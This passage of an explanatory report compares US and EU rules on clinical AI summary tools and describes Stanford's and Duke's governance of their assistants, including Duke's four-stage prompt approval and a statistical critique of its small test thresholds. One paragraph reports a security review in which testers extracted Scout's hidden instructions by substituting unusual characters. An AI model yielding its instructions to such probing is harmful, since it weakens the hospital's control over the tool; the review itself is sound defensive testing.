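| ONC's certification rule on decision support | Vendors of certified EHRs give users facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as its known limitations | Applied from January 2025; ONC proposed removing these disclosures in December 2025 | Possibly, if the EHR vendor supplies it |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospitals set up governance, train staff, monitor quality and report safety events | Voluntary, issued September 2025 | Yes |
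| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Clinicians who use AI for diagnosis review the records it creates and tell patients about it | In effect since September 2025 | Yes, if the clinician uses the summary for diagnosis |
| California Assembly Bill 3030 | AI-written messages to patients about their health carry a disclaimer, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them | In effect since January 2025 | No, unless the summary goes to the patient |
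| EU Medical Device Regulation | Software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs assessment as a device | In force | Unclear; simple storage and search are exempt |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, testing, data governance, human oversight | Postponed to August 2028 for medical devices | Only if it is a device that needs outside assessment |
| NHS England guidance on AI scribes | Hospitals assess clinical safety; generative summarizing probably makes a scribe a medical device | Issued April 2025 | It covers scribes, but the same reasoning would fit chart summaries |

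The Coalition for Health AI is an industry and hospital group that writes standards for medical AI. Its guidance with the Joint Commission is the broadest American document covered here because it applies whether or not a tool makes recommendations. A hospital that followed the guidance would monitor a summary tool's quality after launch, but could do so using only short, tidy charts.

The Texas law requires a clinician to check what the AI wrote. If the assistant's summary includes "takes apixaban", a clinician who compares it with the October note has in some sense reviewed it, but will find no mistake even if the note is out of date. The ONC rule applies to tools that certified EHR vendors supply, so it probably doesn't cover ChatEHR and Scout, which Stanford and Duke built themselves.

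European law comes closer to addressing the problem. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) explain in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems cover testing, the quality of data for the context of use, and assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A company that tested a high-risk assistant only on short, tidy charts would struggle to argue that its data suited a hospital where half the text is duplicated. The Act also requires organizations using high-risk systems to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. This arguably covers a hospital's notes, but notes can be relevant and still contain false statements.

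None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the start date to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). European data protection law, which isn't specific to AI, already requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take reasonable steps to correct errors. This is the clearest duty to fix a wrong note among the rules covered here, though in practice somebody has to notice the error first.

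Mukundan and colleagues argue that an inference can be unjustified even when the record it draws on is correct. They recommend that institutions write down each claim they rely on, the evidence for it, the limits of its use, and what happens if the evidence fails. NIST's framework for managing AI risk includes similar advice, but the framework is voluntary.

### Stanford's governance

Because there are so few binding rules, hospitals decide most of what happens before clinicians get an assistant. Stanford set up its process, the Responsible AI Lifecycle, in 2023. According to Shah and colleagues, it sorts projects by risk and requires an assessment of whether each model is fair, useful and reliable. Some projects also get an ethics assessment, which draws on the views of the people affected and covers questions such as whether to notify patients.

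The ChatEHR team presented its pilot results to Stanford's executives in August 2025. The executives approved a rollout to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners, who had to watch a training video that stressed checking the output before using it in decisions. The team then kept measuring unsupported claims in a sample of summaries, along with response times, costs and user feedback.

Shah and colleagues check Stanford's automations by periodically extracting the records of some test-set patients again and comparing them with the originals. They do this to detect failed data retrieval and changes in upstream documentation. The comparison might show, for example, that a department had started copying forward much longer notes. It would not reveal a sentence that was already false when the team built the test set, unless the clinicians who labeled the records had spotted it.

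### Duke's four stages

Before Scout's wider release, Duke spent January to April 2026 on a security review and on getting approval from its compliance office and a committee that oversees decision support software. The security reviewers tried to make Scout leak data between patients and failed, but they extracted more of its hidden instructions than Duke had intended by substituting unusual characters in their requests. They did not assess whether Scout's answers were clinically correct, which Duke evaluates task by task.

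Since July 9, 2026, doctors and other practitioners have needed only an 11-minute course to use Scout. Duke adds requirements when someone saves a prompt for others to reuse, because a flaw in a shared prompt affects every patient it is used for. Yeh and colleagues set out four stages.

| Stage | Users | What the prompt needs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | The user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1 to 5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least 5 patient cases |
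| Limited launch | About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, now including safety, plus teaching material and a central review |
| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible | Approval by the health system, then continuing automated fact-checks and audits by an LLM judge |

By August 6, 2026, clinicians had saved 752 prompts, two of which had completed the last of the four stages. The saved prompts accounted for 19% of all tasks. In another 26.5%, clinicians reused identical wording for several patients without saving it, and the four stages don't cover those prompts.

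Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds, and the case counts are small. If each case either passes or fails, a success rate above 85% on five cases means passing all five. A prompt that fails on one chart in five would still pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Errors from copied notes may be rarer than that. Suppose one chart in 20 contains a discontinued drug that the prompt's output lists as current. A random sample of five charts would include no such case 77% of the time, and a sample of 30 would include none 21% of the time.

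Duke's thresholds set a minimum number of cases but don't require any of them to be long, heavily copied or contradictory. A team could learn more from the same five cases by including one like Mrs. Doyle's, where a reviewer already knows that her care team stopped the drug and that later notes still list it.
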